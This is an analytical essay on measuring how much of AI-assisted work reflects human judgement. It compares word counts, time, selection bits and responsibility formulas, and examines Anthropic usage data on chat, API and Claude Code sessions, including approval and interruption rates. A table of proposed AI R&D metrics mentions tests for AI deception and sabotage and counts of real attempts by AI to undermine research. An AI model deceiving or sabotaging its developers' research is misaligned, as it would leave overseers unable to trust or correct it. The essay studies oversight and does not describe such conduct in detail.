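A simple count also gives every decision the same weight, although choosing what to study matters more than choosing a file name. It also needs a rule for who gets the credit. *Who Is Doing the Thinking?* (2026), an analysis of first-year students' prompts, credits students only for what they add to the course material. A student who pastes in the whole assignment gets the lowest grade, however long the prompt is. Information from earlier prompts doesn't count again, so a student who explains everything in the first message and then types "continue" ten times would probably get one high grade and ten low ones.

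Changed words or lines are easy to count, but the count doesn't measure how much the changes matter. Deleting "not" can reverse a recommendation that fifty spelling changes would leave intact. In *Who wrote this?*, a blogger describes an article about more than 8,000 public comment letters. Claude typed most of the article's words, but the blogger says that the critical thinking was entirely human. The blogger kept 26 versions, a log of every handoff and the full conversation. Somebody else could use those records to check where each argument came from, which a word count can't show.

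Employers pay for time, so it is a natural unit for them. Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, suggest using software to track how AI researchers divide their time, including how long they spend reviewing AI output. They warn that such software misses mental effort and any thinking people do away from the screen. The human share of total time also depends on how fast the AI is. If a person works for 20 minutes and the model for 5, the human share is 80%. If a faster model needs one minute, the share rises to 95%, even though the person does the same work.

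Interventions and overrides seem closer to judgement, but measures of them can conflict. According to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*, new users of Claude Code let it run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, and very experienced users in over 40%. Experienced users also interrupt it more often, at about 9% of steps compared with 5%. People therefore appear to give up control with experience if it is measured by approvals, but to take more if it is measured by interruptions. Anthropic attributes this to experienced users intervening when something goes wrong instead of checking each step.

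We can't tell whether an override shows good judgement without knowing whether the AI was wrong. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments on whether people rely on AI advice when they should. It excluded studies that measured only how often people agreed with the AI or switched to its answer, because someone can agree often with an accurate system by accepting everything it says, without telling good advice from bad. The 22 studies still used different measures, and the review found no consensus on which is best. The catch rate and false-correction rate avoid the main problem with measuring agreement alone because they count wrong and right outputs separately.

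### Selection in bits

Information theory offers a way to measure the contribution of someone who only picks among drafts and changes no words. One bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. Choosing 1 of 16 drafts supplies at most 4 bits, because four such questions are enough to narrow 16 drafts down to one. In general, choosing one of *n* drafts supplies at most log₂ *n* bits. Doubling the drafts to 32 raises the maximum by only one bit, though the person has twice as much to read.

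A person who picks one of 16 drafts supplies less information if the choice is predictable. Someone who takes the first draft half the time, and otherwise picks evenly among the other 15, supplies about 2.95 bits on average, compared with 4 bits if every draft were equally likely to be picked.

The writer Janus usually reported the bits of selection behind stories made with GPT-3, so readers could tell a lucky first attempt from the best of hundreds. Gwern's *Adding Bits Beats AI Slop* (2025) extends the idea to everything a person does to make an image. For one image, Gwern estimated up to 20 bits from a prompt of about 40 characters, up to 20 from choosing among four images five to ten times, and 13 from about 9,000 earlier ratings that had adapted the image generator to Gwern's taste. A style reference and some small edits brought the total to under 65 bits, compared with under 10 for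 the first image from a prompt of a few words.

The figure of 13 bits for ratings isn't an upper bound, though Gwern describes all these figures that way. Thirteen bits is roughly the information in picking one item out of 9,000. If each of the 9,000 ratings was a separate choice between two images, together they could carry up to 9,000 bits, though few of those would affect any one illustration.

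The essay also gives a reason to think that selection bits can fall without a loss of human judgement. Much of Gwern's selection consisted of rejecting malformed images, such as those with mangled hands. A better generator would make those rejections unnecessary, but the person would still decide what the picture should mean.

The same mathematics applies to approving and rejecting. If a person gives one verdict with probability *p* and the other with probability 1 − *p*, the average verdict carries at most

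−*p* log₂ *p* − (1 − *p*) log₂(1 − *p*) bits.

Users approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts, so each verdict carries at most about 0.19 bits of information. They reject 39% of plans, so a verdict on a plan can carry up to about 0.96 bits, roughly five times as much.

The number of bits is an upper limit on how much a person's verdicts can influence the result. A verdict adds almost nothing if anyone who saw the command could have predicted it. Bits also don't measure whether the influence is good. Someone who rejected 39% of plans at random would supply 0.96 bits per plan without exercising any judgement.

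#### The information in a prompt

In *Measuring Human Contribution in AI-Assisted Content Generation*, Xie, Qi and colleagues (2026) calculate the human contribution as a percentage of the information in a text. They measure, in bits, how improbable the text is to a language model that hasn't seen the person's prompt, and then how improbable it is once the model has the prompt. The human contribution is the percentage by which the prompt reduces the first figure. If a text carries 1,000 bits without the prompt and 250 with it, the human contribution is 75%.

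A request to rewrite a pasted-in story in the second person scored 92.86%, while a request for a 50-word description of an animal that is half elephant and half mouse scored 16.14%. Human annotators agreed with the measure about which of two texts had the larger human contribution in 95.93% of 1,500 pairs, although Xie and colleagues had left out pairs with similar scores.

The score doesn't depend on who wrote the pasted story, so a person who copied it from a website would also get 92.86%. *Who Is Doing the Thinking?* would give no credit to a student who copied it from the course material. Xie and colleagues' score also leaves out what happens after the prompt. They acknowledge that selecting and editing may add significant creative input, and that information isn't the same as creativity.

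### How far the result depends on the person

Douer and Meyer (2018), in *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation*, took a different approach. They asked how uncertain the final action remains to somebody who already knows everything the automation did:

human share = *H*(*Z*|*Y*) / *H*(*Z*)

*Z* is the final action and *Y* is the automation's output. *H*(*Z*) is the uncertainty about the action, in bits, and *H*(*Z*|*Y*) is the uncertainty that remains once *Y* is known. The human share is zero if the person always follows the automation, because no uncertainty remains, and 100% if the person's actions are unrelated to the automation's output.

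If all ten of the loan officer's changes turned refusals into approvals, the officer approves 81% of applications, which gives an uncertainty of 0.70 bits per decision. Someone who knows the software's recommendations can predict the officer's decision on all 800 recommended approvals, and is unsure only about the 200 recommended refusals, of which the officer overturns 5%. The remaining uncertainty averages 0.057 bits per decision across all applications. This is about 8% of 0.70, so the human share is about 8%.

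Douer and Meyer applied the formula to a simulated weapon that classifies objects as targets or non-targets, while an operator decides whether to fire. When the system's measured ability to tell the two apart was more than twice the operator's, the human share fell below 20%. When it was more than three times the operator's, the share was close to zero. These operators were perfectly rational and always had the final say. The human share can therefore fall almost to zero without anyone becoming careless, because following a much better system is sensible.

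Operators kept more influence when their priorities differed from those of the system's designers. With a system three times as good as the operator, the human share was under 10% if both set similar thresholds for firing, but 40% to 50% if the thresholds differed by more than a factor of ten.

In this model, it makes no difference whether the operator must approve an action (in the loop) or can only stop it (on the loop), because the same person with the same information makes the same choice. This result depends on the model's assumption that time doesn't matter. A real operator with three seconds to stop a missile has less influence than one whose approval the missile must wait for.

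More seriously, the formula can't distinguish judgement from chance. Douer and Meyer's measure captures whatever the person adds that can't be predicted from the automation's output. A loan officer who reads every file and independently agrees with the software each time therefore gets a share of zero, the same as one who follows the software without opening a file. An officer who ignores both the files and the software and tosses a coin gets 100%.

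#### Removing the person

A counterfactual measure compares the result with what would have happened without the person. Douer and Meyer describe an older version, which sets an agent's responsibility at 1/(*N* + 1), where *N* is the smallest number of changes to the situation that would make the agent's choice decisive. Suppose a person and an automated check both refuse a dangerous command, and either refusal is enough to stop it. The person's refusal would be decisive if the check had allowed the command. That is one change, so *N* is 1 and the person's responsibility is 1/2. The check's responsibility is likewise 1/2.

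That formula works for a single event whose details are all known, but an organisation usually wants an average over many cases. In Anthropic's permission experiment, the testers' share was 13.6% of the dangerous commands when calculated without the automated check, but only 0.6% when calculated as an addition to the check. The testers' clicks were the same in both calculations, so anyone reporting a counterfactual share has to state which other safeguards are present.

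To measure a person's effect on the quality of work, the result has to be compared with what the AI would have produced alone. This takes more effort because somebody has to produce and grade the AI-only version too, but only this comparison shows whether the person improved the result.

### One article measured in every unit

Suppose a person writes a brief for a 1,000-word article, has a model produce 16 drafts, picks one, changes 40 words and approves the result. The job takes 25 minutes, and the person works for 20 of them.

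Counting decisions requires a list of them. Suppose a person settles five things in the brief, such as the audience and the main argument, then chooses a draft and makes two edits, for a total of eight decisions. The model makes 12 decisions on things such as structure, examples and wording.

| Unit | Calculation | Human share |
|---|---|---|
| Words changed | 40 of 1,000 | 4% |
| Decisions | 8 of 20 | 40% |
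| Time | 20 of 25 minutes | 80% |
| Drafts rejected | 15 of 16 | 94% |
| Selection | Up to 4 bits, all from the person | 100% |
| Final approval | 1 of 1 | 100% |

The human share of the same 25 minutes of work ranges from 4% to 100%, depending on the unit of measurement. It can also vary within a single unit. The person made 8 of 20 decisions, or 40%, if the model's wording counts as one decision, but 8 of 69, or 12%, if each of the 50 sentences counts separately. The share for selection is 100% because nobody else chose among the drafts. That choice supplied about 0.1% of the article's information, which is about 3,000 bits at half a bit per character, the rate Gwern assumed for prompts.

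None of these rows would change if the person had picked a draft at random and swapped 40 words for synonyms. We need grades to tell good choices from arbitrary ones. Suppose graders give the final article 80 points, an average unedited draft from the same brief 74, and an average draft from a one-line request 50. Picking and editing then added 6 points, or 8% of the final grade, and the brief added another 24. The article wouldn't exist if nobody had requested it, so compared with making no request, the person is responsible for all 80 points. A manager who is thinking of dropping the picking and editing should compare the 6 points with the time those steps take.

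### What can distort a trend

Measuring the same unit every year avoids some of these problems, but the measured human share can still change when people's behaviour doesn't. The clearest case is a composition effect. Suppose people make 60% of the decisions in chat and 20% when they work with agents. If agents handle 20% of the work, the overall human share is 0.8 × 60% + 0.2 × 20% = 52%. If agents later handle 60% of the work, it falls to 0.4 × 60% + 0.6 × 20% = 36%, even though the shares within chat and agent use haven't changed.

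The overall human share can fall while people take more control in both chat and agent use. If the human share rose to 65% in chat and 25% with agents over the same period, the overall share would drop from 52% to 41%.

Such a fall could still reflect a real change in who makes the decisions. People who moved their existing work from chat to agents make fewer of the decisions in that work, but if the agents took on extra work that nobody did before, people may decide as much as they ever did. Separate figures for each product don't distinguish these cases, so a researcher would also need to follow the same users or the same kind of task over time. Tracking the kind of task matters because the mix of tasks also changes quickly. In Anthropic's coding data, the share of sessions spent fixing broken code fell from 33% to 19% in seven months.

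A change of method can also make earlier and later measurements hard to compare. For its *Economic Index June 2026 report*, Anthropic sampled more often, added a classifier for what each conversation produced, and separated chat from its agent product Cowork, because chat transcripts no longer fully captured how people used its models. But a jump between the old reports and the new ones might come from the method. Running both methods on data from the same month would measure this effect. If the old method gives a human share of 50% for May and the new one gives 42%, about eight points of any fall between the old and new reports are due to the method.

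#### Review that the logs miss

A product's log records only the review that happens inside the product. Anthropic describes a team at Adobe that lets Claude Code build and check web pages without approvals, and engineers then review the finished code. Engineers at the robotics company Nuro similarly review the results of overnight runs in the morning. Counting approvals would put the human share near zero at both companies, even though people review the work later. These are a vendor's accounts of satisfied customers, so they don't show how carefully anyone reads the code. A researcher could find out by linking each session to the later code review.

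Approval rates have a related problem, because users can write rules that let some commands through without an approval prompt. By June 2026, about half of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written such rules. Suppose a user approves 97 of 100 commands, then writes a rule that covers 50 harmless ones. The user now approves 47 of 50, or 94%, and seems stricter than before.

#### Models as graders and people as witnesses

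In Anthropic's study of coding decisions, a model read the transcripts and judged whether decisions came from the user or Claude. Anthropic checked some of the model's other labels against automatic records, and more than 90% of the sessions it had labelled as creating or changing code did contain code changes. But there is no automatic record of whose idea something was. If Claude suggests a database and the user replies "fine", one grader might credit Claude and another the user. A newer grading model might also judge such cases differently, which would look like a change in users' behavior. A company can guard against this by running the old grader alongside the new one and having people label a sample from every period.

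Asking people directly has its own biases. Chan and colleagues note that staff may overestimate the benefits of AI while it is new, then underestimate them once they are used to it. To protect their reputations, staff may also understate the AI's role in important decisions. Companies might do the same if they fear government intervention, and outsiders would have trouble noticing because most of the data is internal. Chan and colleagues suggest that companies hire outside organisations to run surveys with a standard method.

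### Proposed metrics for AI research

The human share of decisions matters especially in AI companies' own research, because mistakes there can affect every later model. In March 2026, Chan and colleagues proposed 14 metrics for tracking how far AI has automated this research and whether human oversight is keeping up. The feasibility ratings in the table are theirs. The third column shows whether each metric would measure human judgement.

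| Metric | What it records | What it would measure | Feasibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Tests of AI on research tasks | Scores of AI working alone | AI ability | High |
| 2. Comparisons of AI, people and teams | Results of each on the same tasks | Human judgement, if people review the AI's work | Moderate |
| 3. Tests of oversight | Share of deliberate sabotage caught | Judgement of people and tools together | Low to moderate |
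| 4. Misalignment tests | Deception, sabotage and similar behaviour in tests | AI behaviour | High |
| 5. Computing efficiency | Yearly fall in the computing needed for a given score | Pace of progress | Moderate to high |
| 6. Staff surveys | Reported use and time saved | Activity | High |
| 7. AI in high-stakes decisions | Who proposed, analysed and recommended | Partly human judgement | Low to moderate |
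| 8. Researchers' time | Hours on each kind of work | Activity | Moderate |
| 9. Reviews of past output | Defects, by level of human review | Human judgement | Low to moderate |
| 10. Subversion incidents | Real attempts by AI to undermine research | AI behaviour | Low to moderate |
| 11. Headcount and performance | Number, seniority and output of researchers | People available | Moderate to high |
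| 12. Use of computing | Division among training, internal use and customers | Activity | Moderate to high |
| 13. Capital share | Computing as a share of research spending | Spending | High |
| 14. Permission lists | What AI may do without approval | Formal authority | Moderate to high |

The four metrics that relate to human judgement are all rated moderate or lower for feasibility, so companies may publish the figures that are easy to collect, and readers may treat them as evidence about judgement. Capital share, for example, needs only ordinary accounts, but it can rise even if people make all the same decisions as before. If a company spends $60 million on computing and $40 million on everything else, then doubles its computing spending to train a larger model, its capital share rises from 60% to 75%.

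Permission lists are more informative because they show where a person must approve an action. Chan and colleagues point out that the approval may be perfunctory. A list could stay the same for years even if the people on it stopped reading what they approve.

Metric 7 comes closest to measuring the human share of decisions. Each time a company made a major decision, such as starting a large training run, staff would record whether AI had generated the options, supplied the analysis or made a recommendation that people adopted without significant changes. These records would show whether a person weighed several options or accepted the only one offered. But they would rely on self-report and wouldn't show whether the decision was good.

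Metric 9 would show whether review works, but only with careful design. Companies will probably review their riskiest code most thoroughly, and thorough reviewers find more defects, so heavily reviewed code could look worse than code that nobody read. A company could solve this by randomly assigning the level of review for low-risk work and counting only the defects found after review.

Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026) lists more than sixty tasks in AI research and development, such as watching training runs for problems, and groups them into six categories. O\*NET is a US database of the tasks in about 1,000 occupations, but its descriptions are too broad for this purpose. Epoch's researchers rated each task from 0 to 5. At 0, people don't use AI; at 3, AI does large parts but a person still makes the decisions; at 4, AI leads while a person supervises, corrects and approves;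 and at 5, AI does the task from start to finish with little or no human involvement.

A task list helps with composition effects, since researchers can follow the same task from year to year. But Epoch calls the ratings quite subjective and says new tasks may appear and old ones disappear. For instance, AI systems that can share results directly may not need anyone to write a summary memo. An average rating would also be hard to interpret, because thirty tasks rising from 0 to 1 would raise it as much as six tasks rising from 0 to 5, though only the second change takes people out of any task.

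The step from level 3 to level 4 matters most for human judgement, but a rating can't show how much the supervision at level 4 is worth. A company could find out by planting errors in a few level 4 tasks and seeing whether the supervisors catch them.

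## What usage logs of chatbots and coding agents show

Companies that run chatbots and coding agents can see what work their users give to the AI and what they do themselves. Anthropic has published figures from its logs since February 2025 in a series called the Anthropic Economic Index. For each of the first five reports, it sampled conversations from a single week and had a Claude model sort them into five patterns.

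Anthropic counts two of the patterns as automation. In a "directive" conversation, the user hands over a task and Claude completes it with little back-and-forth. In a "feedback loop", the user also hands over the task but comments on the result as needed. It counts the other three as augmentation, in which users work through a task with Claude ("task iteration"), ask it for information or explanations ("learning"), or ask for feedback on their own work ("validation").

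### Chat conversations, 2025 to 2026

| Sample | Augmentation in chat | Automation in chat | Automation in business traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | 56% | 41% | not measured |
| August 2025 | 47% | 49% | 77% |
| November 2025 | 52% | 45% | about 75% |
| February 2026 | 53% | 44% | "decreased sharply" |

An online summary catalogued under Appel, Massenkoff and colleagues' *Anthropic Economic Index Report* (2026) gives the first report's split as 57% augmentation and 43% automation. Anthropic (2026) restated the split in a January report as 56% and 41%; the remaining conversations fit neither label. The two versions roughly agree if the first excludes those conversations, since 41 out of 97 is about 42%.

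Appel, McCrory and colleagues (2025) reported in *The Anthropic Economic Index report* that automation overtook augmentation for the first time in August 2025. The share of directive conversations, one type of automation, rose from 27% to 39% in eight months. They suggested that better models needed fewer follow-up requests or that users had become more confident about delegating, but acknowledged that the user base had also changed.

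About half of the rise in automation may be due to a change in the model that sorted the conversations. Anthropic used Sonnet 3.7 for the March sample and the newer Claude Sonnet 4 for the August sample. When Appel and colleagues sorted the August conversations again with Sonnet 3.7, automation came to 45% instead of 49%. At 45%, automation would have been ahead of augmentation only if more than 10% of conversations fitted neither label, and only 3.9% did in the published August figures. So automation probably overtook augmentation when Sonnet 4 sorted the conversations, but not when Sonnet 3.7 did.

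The fall back to 45% in November is just as uncertain, because Anthropic switched models again, to Sonnet 4.5. The effect of such switches may be modest, as Anthropic says, but the fall was only four points, the same as the difference between the two models in August. Anthropic suggests that new features, such as file creation and memory, may have encouraged people to collaborate more. It also argues that the underlying trend is still towards automation, since the figure was 41% in January 2025. But that four-point rise doesn't establish a trend either if a change of model can move the figure by as much.

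Each of the last three samples had a million conversations, so the sampling error is only about a tenth of a percentage point. Most of the uncertainty comes from who used Claude in the week sampled, what they wanted, and which model classified the conversations.

Business Data Solutions' *Anthropic Economic Index report 5* (2026) gives the split for February 2026 as 53% and 44%, within a point of November's, even though coursework had fallen from 19% to 12% of conversations and personal use had risen from 35% to 42%. Many students were on winter break, and Anthropic notes that its Super Bowl advertisements had just brought in many first-time users.

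In its March report, Anthropic (2026) attributes the slight rise in augmentation to more validation and learning. It also reports more simple factual questions, such as those about sports results and the weather. Asking for a football score is a request for information, which counts as learning and therefore as augmentation, so some of the rise may come from such questions.

### Automation isn't the opposite of curation

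The football score is one example of a wider problem with treating augmentation as a measure of human judgement. Another is a user who asks Claude to edit an email and then to make it more casual, which Anthropic gives as an example of a feedback loop. Anthropic classes this conversation as automation, even though the user has read the output and asked for a change, which is close to what an editor does.

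Business Data Solutions lists the patterns for February 2026, so they can be regrouped. It lists them separately for people who had signed up at least six months earlier and for everyone else.

| Pattern | Anthropic's label | Newer users | Longer-standing users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Directive | Automation | 38.1% | 29.4% |
| Feedback loop | Automation | 11.7% | 12.1% |
| Task iteration | Augmentation | 24.5% | 28.2% |
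| Learning | Augmentation | 21.3% | 24.7% |
| Validation | Augmentation | 4.4% | 5.6% |

People react to Claude's work in two patterns of use, feedback loops and task iteration, which together make up 36% of newer users' conversations and 40% of longer-standing users' conversations. Their combined share is a better rough measure of curation in chat than the augmentation figure, though it misses people who copy the first answer into a document and edit it there.

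Longer-standing users also automate less, in about 42% of conversations compared with 50% for newer users. A shift in the mix of users can therefore outweigh the small changes between reports. If newer users' share of conversations rose from 40% to 60%, automation would rise by 1.7 points without anyone changing their habits, more than the whole change from November to February.

Anthropic had earlier guessed that experienced users would automate more, but says these figures count against that. Claude also rated 73% of longer-standing users' conversations successful, compared with 67% for newer users. The gap shrinks to about three points among people doing the same narrow task, and is about four with further controls for factors such as model and country. People who got poor results may have stopped using Claude and so be missing from the data. The figures are consistent with people getting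 more out of a chatbot by pushing back on its first answer.

A comparison in the January report is weaker evidence for the same conclusion. Claude judged 67% of chat conversations successful, compared with 49% of business records. Anthropic suggests that chats succeed more often because people can clarify and correct course. But each business record is a single prompt and response, sometimes taken from the middle of a longer job, so many of the records judged unsuccessful may be unfinished work.

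### Why automation fell in business traffic

Businesses and developers build Claude into their own software through an interface called the API. This software often runs without a person typing messages, so automation is much more common there than in chat. The sharp fall in API automation in February 2026 is therefore surprising, and the main text of the March report gives no cause.

Other statements in the report make the fall in automation harder to explain. Anthropic writes that augmentation in API traffic increased only slightly. If automation fell sharply, then either many more records fitted neither label or one of the two descriptions is imprecise. Anthropic also says that coding work moved from chat to "more automated workflows" in the API, which should have increased automation there.

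The most likely cause is Claude Code, which is included in the API sample and had grown to a large share of its traffic by February. A coding agent splits one job into many small calls to the model, and each call is a separate record in the sample. A call from the middle of a job contains earlier steps, error messages and test results, so the sorting model may well classify it as iteration, or as none of the five patterns, even if the user typed one instruction at the start and gave no further input.

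An invented example shows how large the effect could be. Suppose ordinary API traffic stays 75% automated, and the sorting model labels 40% of Claude Code's calls as automated. If Claude Code's calls grow from 10% to 50% of the sample, the measured automation rate falls from 71.5% to 57.5%, even though no business has moved any work from AI back to people.

This explanation is an inference. PPC Land, a trade publication, similarly attributes the fall to a shift in how workflows are classified, but Anthropic offers neither explanation. Anthropic could settle the question by publishing the February split with and without Claude Code.

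The fall doesn't mean that businesses were keeping people more involved. Over the same three months, two kinds of API work at least doubled their share of traffic: sales outreach, such as researching potential customers and drafting cold emails, and automated trading, such as monitoring markets and proposing investments.

### A new method in June 2026

In June 2026, Anthropic replaced the seven-day samples with a small sample taken every day. This is an improvement because any single week can be unusual. Tax questions were eight times as common on 14 April as on an average day in May, and the personal share of conversations rises from around 35% on weekdays to just under 50% at weekends.

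The new report can't be used to extend the old series directly. Its main text gives no overall split between automation and augmentation, and it counts ordinary chats together with sessions in Cowork, Anthropic's agent for office work. Even if someone calculated a split from the new data, a rise in automation could come from the growth of Cowork. Joining the two series would again require running both methods on the same month of ordinary chats.

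Anthropic also rates how much freedom Claude has to make decisions, on a scale from 1 ("none") to 5 ("extreme"). The scale dates from the January report, before the new sampling method. It measures autonomy, which is different from automation. Translating a paragraph into French, for example, is highly automated because the user hands over the whole task, but it involves little autonomy because the original text largely determines the translation.

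Average autonomy in chat rose from 3.38 in November 2025 to 3.41 in February 2026, according to Business Data Solutions. The rise is statistically significant because the samples are large, but it is tiny. The difference between products is more than ten times as large: in the June report, Claude Code sessions scored 0.37 points higher than chat and Cowork conversations.

About two thirds of that difference arises because people delegate more in Claude Code even when the kind of task is the same. In chat and Cowork, the median conversation that produces a blog post or article takes 13 rounds, while the median Claude Code session has a single human prompt. A gap of 0.26 points remains when Sonnet models do the work in both places, so the model isn't the main reason. A company that moves its writers from chat to an agent could therefore change how much they decide, even if it keeps the same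 model.

A model can write more without its user becoming less involved. Anthropic compared work conversations about tasks from the best-paid third of occupations with those about tasks from the worst-paid third. In the better-paid group, Claude wrote 1.34 times as much per turn, and users took 1.53 times as many turns. People seem to stay more involved when the work is worth more, although the longer conversations may just reflect harder tasks.

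The June report also linked about 9,700 survey answers to samples of the respondents' sessions. People who automated more were more optimistic about their pay and job prospects and reported learning as much as everyone else. Anthropic acknowledges that these answers can't rule out a loss of skill. Someone whose skills are fading may not notice until they have to work without the AI.

### Who makes the decisions in a coding session

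Anthropic's study of coding decisions, also from June 2026, comes closer to measuring the human share directly. It covers about 400,000 Claude Code sessions by 235,000 people between October 2025 and April 2026. A session usually has about four turns, each with a prompt from the user and the work Claude then does.

A model (Claude Sonnet 4.6) reads each session's transcript and lists all the meaningful decisions. It classifies each one as planning, such as which approach to take and what counts as finished, or execution, such as which files to change and what code to write, and credits it to the user or to Claude. This gives the user's share of planning decisions and of execution decisions for each session.

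Anthropic found that users made, on average, about 70% of the planning decisions and 20% of the execution decisions. Claude made the rest. Planning decisions include whether the work is finished, so a user who leaves that decision to the agent gives up much of the review.

These figures are averages across sessions, not shares of all decisions. Suppose a user makes two of the four execution decisions in a short session and five of the 100 in a long one. The two shares average 27.5%, but the user makes 7 of the 104 decisions, or about 7%. If users leave a larger share of execution decisions to Claude in long sessions, as seems likely, they make less than 20% of all such decisions.

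The model's labels for who decided have some independent support, because the amount of work Claude does between prompts varies with them. Claude takes about ten actions per prompt on average, such as reading a file or running a command. It takes about eight when the user makes more than 80% of the execution decisions, and about 16 when Claude makes more than 80% of the planning decisions. This suggests that the labels are at least partly right, but it can't show whether the true planning share is 70% or 55%.

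Anthropic says that sessions may be too long and complex for human labels to serve as ground truth for checking its classifiers. It instead reports that the classifiers agreed with a stronger model on most sessions. That is a modest standard, because the classifiers and the stronger model could be biased in the same way, crediting Claude too often or too rarely.

#### What expertise adds

The model also rates how much the user seems to know about the task, from novice to expert, based on how precisely they give directions, what they ask Claude to verify, and who corrects whom. An accountant who has never used Python can count as an expert if they tell Claude exactly which rules a reconciliation script must enforce.

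Users with more expertise get more work out of each prompt. A novice's typical prompt leads to about five actions and 600 words of output, while an expert's leads to 12 actions and 3,200 words. Most of this gap seems to come from other differences, such as the kind of work and its value. With those held constant, each step up the expertise scale adds 9% more actions and 13% more output. Over the four steps from novice to expert, that compounds to about 41% more actions and 63% more output, compared with raw differences of 140% and more than 400%.

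Users with more expertise also succeed more often. Anthropic counts a session as a verified success if the model classifies it as having achieved its goal and there is hard evidence, such as passing tests. Novices met this standard in 15% of sessions, and users rated intermediate or higher in 28% to 33%. When something went wrong, novices gave up without any code in 19% of sessions, compared with 5% to 7% for everyone else.

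By contrast, a background in software made little difference. Among sessions that produced code, the verified success rate was 34% for people in software-related jobs and 29% for people in other jobs. If these results hold up, the most useful person to work with a coding agent is someone who understands the problem, even if they can't program. This fits the finding that people still do most of the planning.

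However, the link between expertise and success is partly circular, because both are rated from the same transcript. A user whose session goes smoothly may look more expert than one who is stuck. Asking for tests could also raise both scores, because what users verify counts towards expertise and passing tests count towards success. It would be safer to measure users' knowledge before they start, for instance with a short quiz.

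#### Sessions the study left out, and the missing trend

The study excludes sessions in which Claude Code runs inside an automated pipeline or from a single scripted command. Anthropic describes this non-interactive use as "a substantial share of activity". The study also excludes use through other companies' programming software. The 70% and 20% therefore describe only sessions in which a person was present to make decisions.

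How much this matters depends on what share of all sessions ran without a user, which Anthropic doesn't report. If it were a quarter, and Claude made every decision in those sessions, the human share of planning decisions would fall from 70% to 52.5% and the share of execution decisions from 20% to 15%. The drop would be smaller if decisions made in advance by whoever built the pipeline were counted as human. Still, a company that moved its routine coding into pipelines could make far fewer decisions without affecting the 70% and 20% figures.

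The study does not report how the planning and execution shares changed over time, although its data cover seven months and Anthropic reports several other changes over that period. For example, the share of sessions devoted to operating software rose from 14% to 21%, and the estimated value of the average task rose by 27%. Monthly planning and execution shares would show whether people were handing over more judgement as the models improved. Without them, the study provides a baseline for later comparisons but cannot show whether the human share is falling.

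### How closely people watch the agent

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) includes figures on supervision, some of which cover change over time. The table separates those from comparisons between new and experienced users.

| Measure | From | To | What it compares |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sessions with full auto-approval | about 20% | over 40% | Users with under 50 sessions and users with 750 |
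| Turns that the user interrupts | 5% | about 9% | New and experienced users |
| Human interventions per session | 5.4 | 3.3 | Anthropic's staff, August to December 2025 |
| Longest turns (top 0.1%) | under 25 minutes | over 45 minutes | All users, October 2025 to January 2026 |
| Median turn | about 45 seconds | about 45 seconds | All users, over a few months |

The rise in auto-approval comes from comparing people at different levels of experience. Anthropic describes it as a steady accumulation of trust, but the most experienced users may have been more willing to let the agent run from the beginning. The data include only people who signed up after 19 September 2025, and the study came out in mid-February, so reaching 750 sessions meant starting about five a day. Following the same people from their first session to their 750th would show how much each of them changed.

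At the time, Claude Code asked for approval of every action unless the user changed a setting, so some of the rise may just be due to users discovering that setting. Any rise since August 2026, when Anthropic made auto mode the default for many customers, would be partly due to that change.

Experienced users interrupt more often, which is some evidence that they are still paying attention, but not every interruption is a correction. According to Anthropic, 32% of interruptions supplied missing technical context or corrections, 17% happened because Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much, and others happened because the user already had enough help. If experienced users interrupt for the same reasons as everyone else, they correct or inform Claude mid-task in about 3% of turns.

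People who approve each action can also stop a bad one by refusing it, while people who use auto-approval have to interrupt the agent. Some of the extra interruptions may therefore replace refusals. The study doesn't count refusals and interruptions together, so it can't show whether experienced users step in more or less often overall.

People make some decisions only because the agent asks them to. Claude Code stops to ask for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest, and on complex tasks it stops to ask more often than users interrupt it. In 35% of its stops, it offers a choice between approaches. Anthropic trains Claude to ask these questions, so the company can raise or lower the human share of decisions by changing how readily Claude asks.

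The best published sign that people are intervening less over time comes from Anthropic's own staff. Their interventions per session fell by 39% in about four months, while the success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. The staff build the product and know it unusually well, and the average doesn't adjust for changes in what they used it for. Still, together these changes suggest that at least some of the earlier interventions were repairs that a better system made unnecessary.

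The longest turns, about one in a thousand, also lengthened. With about four turns in a typical session, they occur in at most about one session in 250. Their length declined somewhat after mid-January, when the number of users was doubling and people were returning to work from the holidays. Turn length is also an imperfect measure of autonomy, because a faster model finishes the same work sooner and so appears less autonomous.

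Anthropic argues that models could handle much more autonomy than people give them, noting that METR's time horizon for Claude Opus 4.5 was nearly five hours, far longer than even these turns. It concedes that the two aren't directly comparable, because METR's figure is how long the task would take a person, while a turn's length is how long Claude works. The argument also assumes that people should delegate any task a model succeeds at half the time, and there are good reasons not to when the work has no automatic check.

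#### Agents that businesses build themselves

The same study examined nearly a million tool calls from the API, each a single action by an agent, such as running a program or sending a message. Claude classified 73% of them as having a human in the loop in some way. This is a looser use of the phrase than Baum and Laux's. Anthropic's manual checks found that Claude sometimes reported human involvement where there was none, so the true figure is probably lower.

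Human involvement was also less common in more complex tasks. It appeared in 87% of calls on the simplest tasks, such as editing one line of code, and in 67% on the most complex, such as writing a compiler. Approving every step becomes impractical when there are thousands of them. If mistakes do the most harm in complex tasks, a risk-based policy would involve humans more in those tasks. But Anthropic rated only 0.8% of actions as irreversible, and a business may well review the finished product where Anthropic can't see it.

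### Tasks that agents finish without help

Companies could also measure the share of tasks their agents finish without help. If that share rose, people would be stepping in less often, but the agents wouldn't necessarily have improved, because staff choose which tasks to hand over.

As staff learn what agents are good at, they can raise the completion rate by choosing more suitable tasks, but they may also hand over harder ones, which would lower it. Suppose agents complete 80% of monitoring jobs and 20% of coding jobs. If monitoring grows from a quarter of the jobs to half, the overall rate rises from 35% to 50%, although the agents are no better at either. Testing older and newer agents on the same set of tasks would distinguish improvements in the agents from improvements in delegation.

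A completion rate would also give little information about who reviewed the results, since a programmer may have read every line of the finished code or none of it. The rate would reflect help given during the work, but not how much judgement people applied before and after.

### Counting code that nobody reviewed

A product's logs don't record any later review, so it would help to know how much agent-written code programmers merge into their main projects without anyone reading it. Ideally, these counts would come from someone who doesn't sell agents.

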